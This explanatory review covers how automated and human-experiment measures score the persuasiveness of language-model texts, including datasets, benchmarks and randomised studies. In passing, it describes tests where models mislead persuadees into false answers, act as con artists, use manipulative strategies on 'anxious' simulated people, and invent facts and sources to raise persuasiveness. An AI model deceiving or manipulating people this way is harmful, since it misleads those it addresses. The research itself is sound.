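# Automated measures of persuasion and their limits: scoring a single text and deciding who won a debate

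## What a persuasion score measures and what it can be checked against

An automated persuasion measure is software that scores a text, or the language model that wrote it, for persuasiveness without running an experiment on people. The texts range from a single paragraph to a long debate between two models. Researchers use the scores to compare language models, and AI developers and regulators want them when they weigh the risks of a new model. Persuasion is hard to measure this way because a program can inspect the claims, evidence and tone of a text, but any change of mind happens in the reader.

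### Persuasion and the roles in it

A widely used definition, from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, describes persuasion as a successful intentional effort to influence another person's mental state through communication, while that person keeps their freedom of choice. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) reports this definition in its survey of more than 150 articles on computational persuasion. The freedom condition excludes threats and force, but the word "successful" matters more for measurement. On a strict reading, a speech that influences nobody isn't persuasion, so no program could find persuasion in a text before someone had read it.

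People who test language models often drop that condition. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, follow O'Keefe but count any intentional effort to influence opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication. This definition is more convenient because a failed attempt still counts and can score zero. The targets should also include attitudes, meaning how far someone is for or against something. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, add getting people to say particular things, which covers cases where nobody's belief changes.

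The definition does not require honesty. Dementaviciute and colleagues include both rational persuasion, which works openly through arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which works covertly, for example by planting a false belief. A text that uses either can get a high score.

A persuader tries to change the belief, attitude or behaviour of a persuadee. Many tests add a judge, a third party that rates texts or names a winner. A person or a language model can fill any of these roles, and in a fully automated test models may fill all of them. When Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on the same fifteen language models, they used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini as the persuadee and GPT-4o as the judge, wherever a test needed either. The judge reads the same words as the persuadee, but nobody is trying to change its opinion, so when it picks the more persuasive of two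 texts it is in effect predicting their effect on someone else.

### The effect of a text and the impression it makes

Suppose a city is considering a tax on sugary drinks, and a campaigner writes a page in favour of it. The persuasive effect of that page is the difference between two states of the same audience:

persuasive effect = average outcome with the text − average outcome without the text

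The outcome can be a belief, such as agreement with the tax on a scale from 0 to 100, or an action, such as signing a petition. For a single reader *i*, the effect is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), where Yᵢ(1) is what the reader thinks or does after reading the page and Yᵢ(0) is what the same reader would have thought or done without it. Nobody can observe both, so experimenters split an audience at random, show the page to one half and compare the averages. If the readers average 54 and the others 50, the estimated effect is 4 points. The average would be the same whether every reader moved by 4 points or one in ten moved by 40 and the rest did not move.

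A persuasion score depends on both the text and its audience. Dentists and shopkeepers could read the same page and change their views by different amounts, or in opposite directions. The score also depends on what the audience would have believed without the text, which may differ from what they believed before reading it. If a story about childhood diabetes fills the news during the experiment, agreement may rise even among people who never saw the campaigner's page, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the effect of the news coverage to the page.

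When the audience is a language model, a researcher can make the missing comparison by running the same model with and without the text. *How Persuasive Is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score based on this, called TPS, which measures how far a passage shifts a model's original spread of answers towards a target spread. The score uses the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least probability that must be moved, weighted by how far it moves, to turn one spread into the other. A passage that raises an answer's probability from 10 to 40 per cent can therefore register even if another answer remains the most likely. TPS measures the effect on that model and does not show whether people would respond in the same way.

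Perceived persuasiveness is how persuasive a reader or judge says a text is, whether or not it changed anyone's mind. A lifelong supporter of the sugar tax might give the campaigner's page nine out of ten without their support changing. A shopkeeper might give it three out of ten and complain about the tone, yet become noticeably less opposed than they would otherwise have been. The ratings suggest that the page worked on the supporter, but it had a persuasive effect only on the shopkeeper.

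Perceived persuasiveness can also differ from the quality of the reasoning. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) covers debates among 22 human and model participants on a platform that enforces turn-taking, tracks what each speaker has committed to and determines a logical winner by formal rules. Crowd workers separately made 9,702 pairwise judgements of persuasiveness. All nine language-model set-ups took the top places in the crowd's ranking but fell substantially in the logical one. Neither ranking measures persuasive effect, since a reader can pick the better debater without changing position on the topic.

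### Three things called ground truth

Anyone who builds an automated score has to check it against some standard, usually called "ground truth". In work on persuasion, the term can mean an outcome label, a reference text or an answer key, and these are not interchangeable.

An outcome label is a record of how people responded to a text. For the sugar-tax page, it might be the 4-point gap between readers and non-readers, or fifty people's verdicts on which of two pages they found more convincing. Such verdicts are labels of perceived persuasiveness, and a program trained on them learns to predict verdicts. Bozdag and colleagues use "ground-truth" to mean scores from human annotators. They list two common statistics for comparing these with predicted scores. Pearson's *r* is high when the predicted and human scores lie close to a straight line, and Spearman's *ρ* is high when both put the texts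 in a similar order. In April 2024, researchers at the AI developer Anthropic described an attempt to automate their own human study. They reported that the model-based scores "did not correlate well with human judgments", in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*. That result applies to the models of early 2024, but comparison with human judgments is the right check for later models too.

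A reference text is a second text that the scored text is compared with. For the sugar tax, it could be a health charity's existing leaflet or an argument for the tax written by a well-known model. Rationale, one of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, uses a reference text. The tested model gets a debate topic and two arguments on the same side of it, and explains why a speaker should prefer one of them. The judge then compares that explanation with one that GPT-4 wrote for the same choice, once in each order, because judges can favour whichever text comes first. The score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, with a tie counting as half a win, so 0.5 means level with GPT-4. A reference text doesn't show whether the judge is accurate. To check that, Dementaviciute and colleagues used outcome labels, in this case 211 human verdicts, and found that the judge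 agreed with 77 per cent of them.

An answer key is the known correct answer to the question under dispute. Whether a city *should* tax sugary drinks has no answer key, because nobody can look up the answer. A factual question inside the argument may have one, such as whether sales of the taxed drinks fell in the first year. If the city's figures show that they did, a tester can instruct a persuader to argue that they did not, and count how many persuadees end up giving the wrong answer. In the test that Dementaviciute and colleagues call False Claim, the tested model uses one of eleven set strategies to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false answer, and the score is the share of cases in which the persuadee then repeats that answer. The key establishes that the answer is false, but it can't be used to check how persuasive the paragraph is, since even an accurate paragraph may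 persuade nobody.

So saying that a score "matches ground truth" means little unless the reader knows which of these its makers used. Dementaviciute and colleagues hold that persuasiveness has no gold standard, so they asked whether the nine tests agree with one another rather than which is right.

### Absolute and relative scores

An absolute score is a number given to one text by itself, such as a 7 for the sugar-tax page. A relative score only places a text above or below others. For example, the page might be judged more persuasive than the charity's leaflet, or win 80 per cent of its comparisons. Bozdag and colleagues find both kinds in the older research on argument quality, where annotators either rated arguments one at a time or picked the better of two.

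Relative scores do not show how large an effect is. If one page raises support for the tax by 5 points and a second raises it by 10, an accurate comparison favours the second. It would also favour the second if the increases were a tenth and a fifth of a point. Making more comparisons does not fix this. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* ranks all 22 debaters from pairwise judgements using a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each debater a strength so that the gap between two strengths predicts how often one beats the other. Adding the same amount to every strength leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no zero point that corresponds to persuading nobody.

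A different weakness of absolute scores is that their units may be meaningless. If a model acting as judge gives a text a 7, that doesn't mean the text would shift any particular group's opinion by 7 points, and another judge with the same preferences might have given it a 5. The score becomes informative once someone has calibrated it against outcome labels from a known audience.

The two types are easy to confuse. In a test that Dementaviciute and colleagues call Rewrite Text, the tested model rewrites a human text to make it more persuasive. A smaller program, trained on human comparisons, then reads the original and the rewrite as a pair and returns a single figure. A positive figure means only that the program rates the rewrite as more persuasive than that particular original, though it looks like an absolute score.

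### Why people want automated measures, and what kinds exist

Experiments on people are the direct way to estimate a persuasive effect, but they are expensive. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, an account by researchers who ran such experiments, reports that effects are typically small, so telling AI systems apart takes far more participants than usual. By a standard rule of thumb, an experimenter needs about 16*s*²/*d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d* between them at the 5 per cent significance level, where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 2-point difference between two models takes about 2,500 readers per model, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 10,000. Testing fifteen models at the latter precision would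 take about 150,000 readers. For comparison, the findings from the UK's AI Security Institute presented in Gausen (2025), *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, rest on nearly 100,000 participants and cover deception and relationship-seeking as well as persuasion.

Speed also matters, because a developer may have replaced a model by the time a large study of it is finished. Ethics also limits what researchers can do to people. False Claim requires 1,320 misleading paragraphs from each model, or 19,800 across fifteen models. Another of the nine tests gives the persuader fifteen manipulative strategies to use on persuadees with personalities such as "anxious" or "emotionally sensitive". An ethics board would be very unlikely to approve that test with real anxious people, but researchers can repeat it on a simulated persuadee any number of times.

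Dementaviciute and co-authors' structured review, *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026), makes the same case for automation but grants that studies with people are closer to real life. It covers 30 fully automated methods from 27 papers. Depending on the method, the tested model writes a single persuasive text, talks with a simulated persuadee, or argues in a debate among several models. Its aim ranges from honest advocacy on a social issue to deceiving the persuadee into accepting a falsehood. The methods also differ in where the score comes from, and the table gives an example of each source from the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran.

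| Source of the score | Example | The number |
|---|---|---|
| A model acting as judge | Benign Request: talk a resisting persuadee into something harmless | The judge's rating of the attempt, from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| A program trained on human judgements | Rewrite Text: make a human-written text more persuasive | Rating of the rewrite relative to the original |
| The persuadee's own report | Reduce Meat: persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change on a seven-point questionnaire about intentions, from −6 to +6 |
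| A rule applied to the conversation | MakeMePay: play a con artist asking for a donation | Average dollars the persuadee gives, out of 100 |
| A dataset with an answer key | Mislead Debate: defend a wrong answer among three models | Change in the share of the other two that choose the wrong answer, from −1 to 1 |

The source of the score can matter more than the setting. In Benign Request, the score is the judge's opinion of the attempt and does not depend on whether the persuadee accepts or refuses. A persuader could therefore fail in every conversation and still score well, even though the setting resembles a test of persuasive effect.

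Other automated tests measure whether a model is willing to attempt persuasion, rather than whether it succeeds. One is the APE benchmark, which records whether models try to persuade on harmful topics such as conspiracy theories and violence. It is listed in the LLM Persuasion Safety Hub's *Resources*, a list of datasets and code that grew out of work on the review.

The review reports comparisons with people for only some of its methods. Dementaviciute and colleagues summarise agreement with people as strong for methods that score how persuasive an argument seems, and mixed for methods that try to measure changes in belief or behaviour. This may be partly because a person can judge in a minute which of two arguments is better, while finding out whether an argument changed anyone takes an experiment.

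## Getting outcome labels from people

Collecting new outcome labels is slow, so many researchers reuse a few public datasets, and the event treated as persuasion differs greatly between them. In one, it is a reader's rating of a claim going up by a point or two. In others, it is a forum user awarding a symbol, a crowd worker picking the better of two arguments, or somebody liking a tweet. A program that predicts one of these events well may predict the others poorly.

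### Ratings before and after reading

In April 2024, Anthropic released the dataset that comes closest to measuring a change of mind. Its researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have settled views, such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each. People and five Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for these 56 claims. Participants rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read one argument for it, and rated it again. Each argument's label is the average stance change, the second rating minus the first, across three readers.

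The 3,882 annotations in the *Persuasion Index* dataset (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are almost certainly individual ratings rather than separate arguments. Each claim had three arguments by people and twenty by models (five models, four prompts each), for a total of 1,288 arguments. Three readers per argument would give 3,864 ratings, which is close to the reported count.

The difference matters because each label comes from only three readers. Most participants either kept the same rating or raised it by one point, so a typical label is the average of something like 0, 0 and 1. If one of those readers had been in a different mood, the label could have doubled or dropped to zero. Anthropic compared its models on averages over hundreds of arguments, which are much steadier than the label of any single argument.

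A reader's prior belief affects the label because the rating scale has limits. A reader who starts at 7, the top of the scale, cannot go up, and one who starts at 6 can rise by only one point, however good the argument is. Gong and colleagues therefore remove participants with extreme starting opinions, then count a reader as persuaded only if the rating rose by more than one point. This is sensible, but the remaining labels don't cover anyone who started with a strong view.

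Anthropic's researchers also worry that people who have just given a rating of 4 may stay close to it, which would make the reported shifts too small, or that people may exaggerate their shifts to seem persuadable, which would make them too large. Nobody knows the size of either effect in this dataset.

As a control, some participants read arguments, written by Claude 2, against indisputable facts such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely changed. Careless clicking therefore probably didn't cause the shifts on the other claims, but politeness still could have. A reader might go from 4 to 5 on rules for space exploration to be agreeable, but would feel silly doing the same on the freezing point of water. A better control would have people rate the same 56 claims twice, with something irrelevant to read in between.

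A text can also get a high persuasiveness label without making a good argument. Of the four prompts, the one that allowed the model to make up facts and sources was the most persuasive overall.

### Deltas on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and other users try to change it. Posters award a "delta" (Δ) to a reply that changes their mind. Researchers like deltas because they come from arguments between people who were not taking part in a study.

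Turning the forum into data takes a lot of selection. In *What Changed Your Mind*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020) used discussions from January 2013 to May 2015. They dropped any discussion with fewer than ten challengers or no delta, along with any reply of 50 words or fewer. They then paired a line of argument that had earned a delta with one from the same discussion that had not, for a total of 12,879 pairs.

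Pairing within a discussion is this label's main strength, because both lines of argument address the same person, opinion and topic. However, it excludes posters whom nobody persuaded. The data can therefore show which challenger persuaded a poster who changed their mind, but not how likely an argument is to persuade anyone.

The persuadee is also a single, unusual person who has asked strangers on a forum to argue with them. The forum is meant for people willing to concede, so the same argument might fail at a family dinner. A missing delta doesn't show that an argument failed, because the poster may have stopped reading or may already have given a delta to someone who made the same point earlier. Zeng and colleagues kept the arguments of every challenger in an exchange because any of them might have contributed to the outcome. A delta also doesn't record how much the poster's view changed,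 so a small concession and a complete reversal can look the same.

Winning and losing exchanges differ in some ways that have little to do with persuasion. Zeng and colleagues found that winning exchanges tended to be shorter, perhaps because the conversation stops once the poster gives in. A program trained on the raw data could predict the winners quite well by counting turns, so the researchers cut the paired exchanges to equal length.

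### Likes on paired tweets

Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, used likes as the label for PersuasionBench, a large automated benchmark. They started from 180 million tweets by company accounts. Raw like counts would mostly reflect which company had more followers, so they found about 1.57 million pairs of tweets from the same account, posted within 45 days of each other, with similar content but clearly different numbers of likes. The pairs are meant to approximate an experiment in which the sender, the audience and the season stay the same and only the message differs.

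The design is clever, but like counts don't account for how many people saw each tweet. A tweet will look more persuasive if the platform showed it to ten times as many people or a celebrity shared it. Followers who had already seen the first version may also have ignored the second. Singh and colleagues removed tweets with fewer than four likes, so the least successful tweets are missing as well.

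Likes are a questionable measure of persuasion, because people who follow a coffee chain and like its tweets have seldom changed their minds about coffee.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether language models could tell which tweet in a pair had done better, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Without examples, GPT-3.5 managed 44 to 47 per cent, GPT-4 52 to 54 and GPT-4o 57 to 58. With ten examples, GPT-4o reached about 60 to 62 per cent. A much smaller model that they had trained on the tweets reached 77 to 81 per cent. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the low figures are weak evidence about current ones. The trained model's lead suggests that it had learned what the followers of company accounts like, and that a general sense of good persuasive writing was a poor substitute.

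### Votes on the more convincing argument

The simplest way to get a label is to show people two arguments and ask which is more convincing. Votes are quick to gather, and every pair gets an answer. UKPConvArg is a well-known collection of such votes by crowd workers. Gong and colleagues use 11,650 of its pairs, along with 14,003 pairs from an IBM collection labelled for argument quality.

However, these labels measure perceived persuasiveness, and voters may prefer the argument they already agreed with. Comparing two arguments for the same side reduces this problem, but a voter can still favour the one that gives their own reasons. Length also affects the votes. When Gong and colleagues removed groups of features from their program for predicting the UKPConvArg votes, style was among the groups that mattered most, and much of its contribution came from length.

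Gong and colleagues fitted the same program separately to UKPConvArg, the IBM pairs, ChangeMyView and Anthropic's ratings, and the results suggest how much the labels differ. Explicit logical structure, marked by words such as "because" and "therefore", was a dominant predictor of the UKPConvArg votes, but its weight was indistinguishable from zero on the other three datasets.

### Whether the higher-rated message persuades more

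Campaign designers relied on ratings long before language models could write adverts. A health agency with two anti-smoking adverts would show them to some smokers, ask how effective each one seemed, and run the one rated higher. In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe reviewed studies that had measured both ratings and actual effects. Across 151 pairs of messages, the message rated higher was also the more effective one 58 per cent of the time.

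O'Keefe reported that 58 per cent was not significantly different from chance. The result was close to significant, since 151 tosses of a fair coin will usually give between 42 and 58 per cent heads. Even if the ratings do slightly better than chance, 58 per cent is a poor result for a procedure meant to choose between messages.

In reply, Cappella defended the ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure, and Davis and Duke argued that the success of real public health campaigns supported their use. Supporters could also cite *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007), which had pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude.

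O'Keefe answered that such correlations compare people, while a campaign designer needs to compare messages. The two comparisons can give different results. In an invented example, three people read each of two pages in favour of a sugar tax, rate it, and then say how much they support the tax.

| Page | Ratings out of 10 | Support afterwards, out of 100 | Average rating | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
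| A | 9, 7, 5 | 80, 60, 40 | 7 | 60 |
| B | 8, 6, 4 | 85, 65, 45 | 6 | 65 |

Ratings and support have a correlation of 0.90 across the six readers, but page A has the better ratings and page B leaves its readers more in favour. O'Keefe admitted to having confused correlations across readers with correlations across messages in the 2018 review. The average correlation between ratings and effects was effectively zero (−0.05) across 35 studies when that review compared messages.

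The correlation across people is positive anyway, plausibly because people's existing intentions affect both their ratings and their behaviour. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting is likely both to find an anti-smoking advert convincing and to quit, while a committed smoker will probably do neither. The ratings would then predict who quits even if the advert had no effect on anyone.

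For many pairs of messages, it may be close to impossible for raters to predict which is more persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to mention the other side. The average differences in persuasiveness were small. If two messages have nearly the same effect, sampling noise will often decide which one scores higher in the experiment, and raters cannot predict that.

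Experience doesn't seem to help much either. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes how researchers measured the effects of political messages in an experiment with 23,167 people, some of whom saw no message. The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict the results, and both groups did little better than guessing. So votes are good evidence of what people find convincing, but anyone who uses them as labels of persuasive effect needs to show separately that votes match that effect.

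### Live conversations with a control group

The strongest current design avoids many of these problems by randomising people and giving some of them no persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting the data.

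In the first three experiments, persuadees rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances on three questions, each scored from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically of six turns and 14 minutes, and answered the same questions again. Software randomly assigned each persuadee on arrival to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

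People in the neutral-chat group also answered the questions twice and talked to an AI, so any drift that comes from taking part should appear there too. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the persuasive effect as the gap between the groups' final ratings, after adjusting for starting opinion, issue and the number of conversations a persuadee had already had. Their statistical model also allows for differences in how skilled persuaders are and how agreeable persuadees are. UK AISI, the government institute that supported the work, had used the same basic comparison with a control group in earlier experiments on 19 language models.

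Averaged over the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people 13.9 points further than the neutral chat did. The human persuaders included ordinary participants, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The results for the debaters and canvassers were:

| Persuader | Compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 6.0 points less |
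| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 points less |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points less |
| AI held to human speed and message length | 4.2 points less |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written at key moments. They only matched an AI limited to messages of about 55 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half. Without those limits, the AI wrote almost 300 words at a time and replied in under a second.

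Speed seems to matter because it allows more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of *accurate* claims predicted the effect less well. As with Anthropic's deceptive prompt, even a carefully measured persuasive effect doesn't show that the persuader told the truth.

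Hackenburg and colleagues discuss most of the design's weak points. The persuadees were paid volunteers talking to strangers. The platform blocked pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply, which may have held them back. In the first two experiments, the dropout rate was slightly lower in the AI and control groups than in the others, but AI's advantage held under the least favourable assumptions about the dropouts.

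Politeness is harder to rule out, because a neutral chat gives people no hint of which answer would please anyone. It is less of a threat to the comparison between AI and human persuaders, since both were plainly arguing for something. Hackenburg and colleagues also had 2,782 of the persuadees rate their attitudes again five to ten months later. Among these people, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to be only politeness. The follow-up can't show how much of the 11-point drop in the AI effect was real persuasion that faded and how much was never persuasion.

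### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of ratings. After a conversation, persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per persuadee and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. About four and a half months later, the persuadees received another £1, and neither kind of conversation detectably affected what they did with it.

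A donation is better evidence than a rating because the persuadee gives up money, although £1 from an unexpected bonus is not much. A donation is also a different outcome from a rating, and labels for one outcome may not work for another. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but the models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. People's sense of having learned something was associated with attitude change but not with signing.

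Older research is more encouraging. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* reports a later review by O'Keefe, covering 317 studies that each compared two messages. The message that did better on attitudes also did better on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons, and the message that did better on intentions also did better on behaviour in 102 of 109. Most of the studies compared two versions of a message, such as one stressing gains and one stressing losses, so the results may not carry over to long conversations in which an AI can choose its own approach. For now, a developer worried about petitions or donations would do well to get labels for those actions rather than rely on attitudes.

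### What a label belongs to

An outcome label depends on who was persuaded and when their opinion was measured, so it isn't a property of the text alone, as word count is. The measured effect of the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied fell by about 85 per cent between the first survey and the follow-up. On a scale that stops at 100, a conversation that moves someone from 50 to 64 can't move someone who starts at 95 by the same 14 points. A reply that earns a delta from a person who asked for a challenge may also only irritate someone who didn't.

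A label therefore applies to a text as read by a particular audience, with a particular starting opinion, at a particular time. Some researchers have collected data with this in mind. UC Santa Cruz's *The Persuasion and Personality Corpus* comes from experiments on whether emotional and factual arguments work better on different kinds of people. Anthropic's data include the first rating as well as the second, so a user can at least see each reader's starting opinion.

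Ratings also depend on what people knew and believed when they gave them, which is harder to preserve. One claim in Anthropic's study was that governments or others should regulate emotional AI companions, and the researchers chose such topics because there had been little public debate about them. People who have heard that debate since then may start from a different opinion and already know the best arguments. A program trained on the 2024 ratings will still score a new text on the subject, but the score will be a guess about how the 2024 readers would have responded.

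## Scoring one text by itself

Few automated methods take a single text, such as a draft leaflet, and return a score for how persuasive it is. Most compare the text with another or show it to a simulated reader, because persuasiveness also depends on who reads the text and what they already think.

### One text, many effects

Suppose readers rate their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading a page of statistics, and would not have changed their ratings without it. Readers in group A move from 2 to 4. Readers in group B start at 6 and stay there. The average effect of the page is then

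average effect = (share of readers in A × 2) + (share of readers in B × 0)

The effect is 1.0 in an even mix of the two groups, 1.6 if four fifths of the readers are in group A, and zero if they are all in group B. Each figure is a correct measurement of the same page, and a program could not determine from the wording which one to report.

A change of audience can change the ranking of texts as well as their scores. Suppose a second page tells a personal story, and moves group A from 2 to 2.5 on average and group B from 6 to 7. In an even mix, the story has an effect of 0.75, which is smaller than the effect of the statistics. If four fifths of the readers are in group B, the story has the larger effect, at 0.9 compared with 0.4. The story ranks higher whenever group A makes up less than 40 per cent of the audience.

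Starting opinions matter this much in real data as well. In Anthropic's ratings, Gong and colleagues found that 97 per cent of readers who began in the strongest agreement ended there, as did 74 per cent of those who began in the strongest disagreement. Gong and colleagues also point out that a text doesn't contain its source's reputation or the relationship between writer and reader.

Scoring one text with a program therefore requires assuming an audience. The program's developers may choose that audience, but more often it comes from the training data or the language model they use.

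### Training a program on people's ratings

The most direct approach is to train a program to predict the ratings people have already given to a set of texts. The program turns each text into numbers, such as word counts or a language model's internal representation of the text, and adjusts its weights to minimise the squared differences between its predictions and the ratings. It can then score any new text on the raters' scale. Squared differences are smallest on average when each prediction equals the average rating for that text, so even a perfect program of this kind would only predict the average rating those raters would have given.

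In 2020, IBM researchers published a well-known training set of about 30,000 short arguments on 71 topics. Crowd workers decided whether they would recommend each argument to a friend preparing a speech, and the researchers combined the answers into a quality score between 0 and 1. A program trained on these scores learns which arguments people would recommend. The workers had to set aside their own views of the topic, so the scores don't measure whether an argument changed anyone's opinion.

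In *SAD*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on the number of likes that arguments received on ChangeMyView, and they report that its scores agree well with human judgements. However, the likes come mostly from onlookers, so a popular reply may not have persuaded the original poster.

In *Decoding Persuasiveness in Eloquence Competitions*, Barkar, Chollet and colleagues compared trained programs with direct ratings by a language model. They used 227 talks from a French contest in which doctoral students explain their research in three minutes. Three people had rated each talk's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and the programs predicted these ratings from transcripts.

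One program used word-level features, such as vocabulary richness and emotional words. Another used a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions about structure, metaphor, storytelling and other criteria, drawn partly from speaking coaches. Barkar and colleagues also asked the model Llama 3 to rate the talks directly. As a baseline, they predicted the average rating for every talk.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Median error |
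|---|---|---|
| Regression on word features | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Regression on a model's answers about criteria | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3's direct rating | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| The average rating for every talk | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Word features had the lowest root mean squared error, a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. Barkar and colleagues conclude that such features remain the most accurate approach, but the rest of their results make this doubtful. The median error with word features was slightly larger than the error from predicting the average every time.

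The paper also reports *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average test rating. The word features got −0.03. This doesn't fit their error of 0.51, which the baseline's figures imply should give an *R*² of about 0.27. If the −0.03 is right, the features did no better than guessing the average. The test set was also small, about a fifth of the 227 talks.

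The direct ratings did worse than a method that ignored the talks. Some of that error may come from a difference in scale, since a model could put the talks in the right order and still score them all too low. The human ratings were also an unreliable standard. Barkar and colleagues report 11 per cent agreement between raters, who judged whole presentations, while the programs had only the words.

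### Counting what the text contains

The Persuasion Index, which Gong and colleagues released in June 2026, is easier to inspect. It describes a text on 15 dimensions, including evidence, politeness, sentiment and urgency, and splits these into 55 sub-features. Word lists and simple rules measure most of the sub-features. Gong and colleagues wrote starter lists from theories of persuasion, used a language model to suggest additions, and had people filter the suggestions. They then froze the lists, so the same text always gets the same numbers.

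Many of the sub-features measure how densely certain words occur. If *r* is the number of matches per 100 words, the score is

score = 1 − e^(−0.5*r*)

If a 300-word page in favour of a sugar tax contains six matches from a list, *r* is 2 and the score is 0.63. Twelve matches would give 0.86 and twenty-four would give 0.98, so each extra match adds less than the one before. Other sub-features are either 1 or 0, depending, for example, on whether the page contains a web link. The score for a dimension is the average of its sub-features.

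This produces a profile of the page but not yet a measure of how persuasive it is. Gong and colleagues get that measure from a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the profile by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the text persuades. The weights come from outcome labels. The score therefore depends on how the people who wrote the word lists define evidence or politeness, and on how much weight each gets from the people behind the labels.

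The index is fairly good at detecting the rhetoric it is meant to measure. Gong and colleagues showed people pairs of texts, one scoring high on a dimension and one scoring low, and asked which showed more of that quality. Their answers matched the index in 86 per cent of 289 comparisons.

Predicting persuasion is harder. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the index with all 55 sub-features and for GPT-4o, a 2024 model given a minimal prompt and no training examples. The last column, calculated from the precision and recall that Gong and colleagues report, shows the share a program would get right by always giving the more common answer.

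| Dataset | Texts in each prediction | Persuasion Index | GPT-4o | More common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg (votes) | Two | 77.5% | 85.5% | 52% |
| IBM (quality ratings) | Two | 59.0% | 65.0% | 51% |
| ChangeMyView (deltas) | One | 58.5% | 52.8% | 52% |
| Anthropic (change in rating) | One | 53.3% | 32.8% | 67% |

Only the last two rows test scoring one text by itself. On ChangeMyView, the index has a small but real advantage over guessing. On Anthropic's data, always answering "not persuaded" would have done much better than the index.

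That comparison is a little unfair, because Gong and colleagues trained the index to give both answers equal weight, which lowers accuracy when one is more common. It is fairer to look separately at the cases in which the reader was persuaded and those in which the reader was not. The index predicted persuasion for 54 per cent of the first group and 47 per cent of the second. A coin toss would give the same percentage for both, so the index did slightly better than chance.

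GPT-4o predicted persuasion in about 99 per cent of the Anthropic cases. It was asked only whether the text was persuasive, and a competent 250-word argument usually is in the everyday sense, even if it doesn't change a particular reader's mind. Newer models may do better, but the question would still be unclear.

Some of the errors are unavoidable. A program that sees only the text must make the same prediction for all three readers of an argument. If one reader changed their mind and the other two did not, at least one prediction will be wrong, however good the word lists are.

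The right weights also seem to depend on the topic. When Gong and colleagues fitted the index separately to topics in the IBM data, sentiment had a weight of 0.53 for arguments about selling violent video games to children and −0.33 for arguments about vegetarianism. Each topic had only a few hundred arguments, so some of this difference may be noise. If it is real, adding emotional language would raise a text's expected rating in one debate and lower it in the other, so a single formula for all topics would get one of them wrong.

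### Asking a language model for a rating

Asking a language model to rate a text from 1 to 10 takes much less work. The prompt usually doesn't mention an audience, so the rating depends on whatever average reader the model learned in training, and nobody can look up that reader's age, politics or starting opinion.

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested how well such ratings match people's. They used 631 opening debate speeches, which averaged about 600 words. Expert debaters had given 152 of them, and older automated systems had produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 language models a prompt based on the instructions those people had followed.

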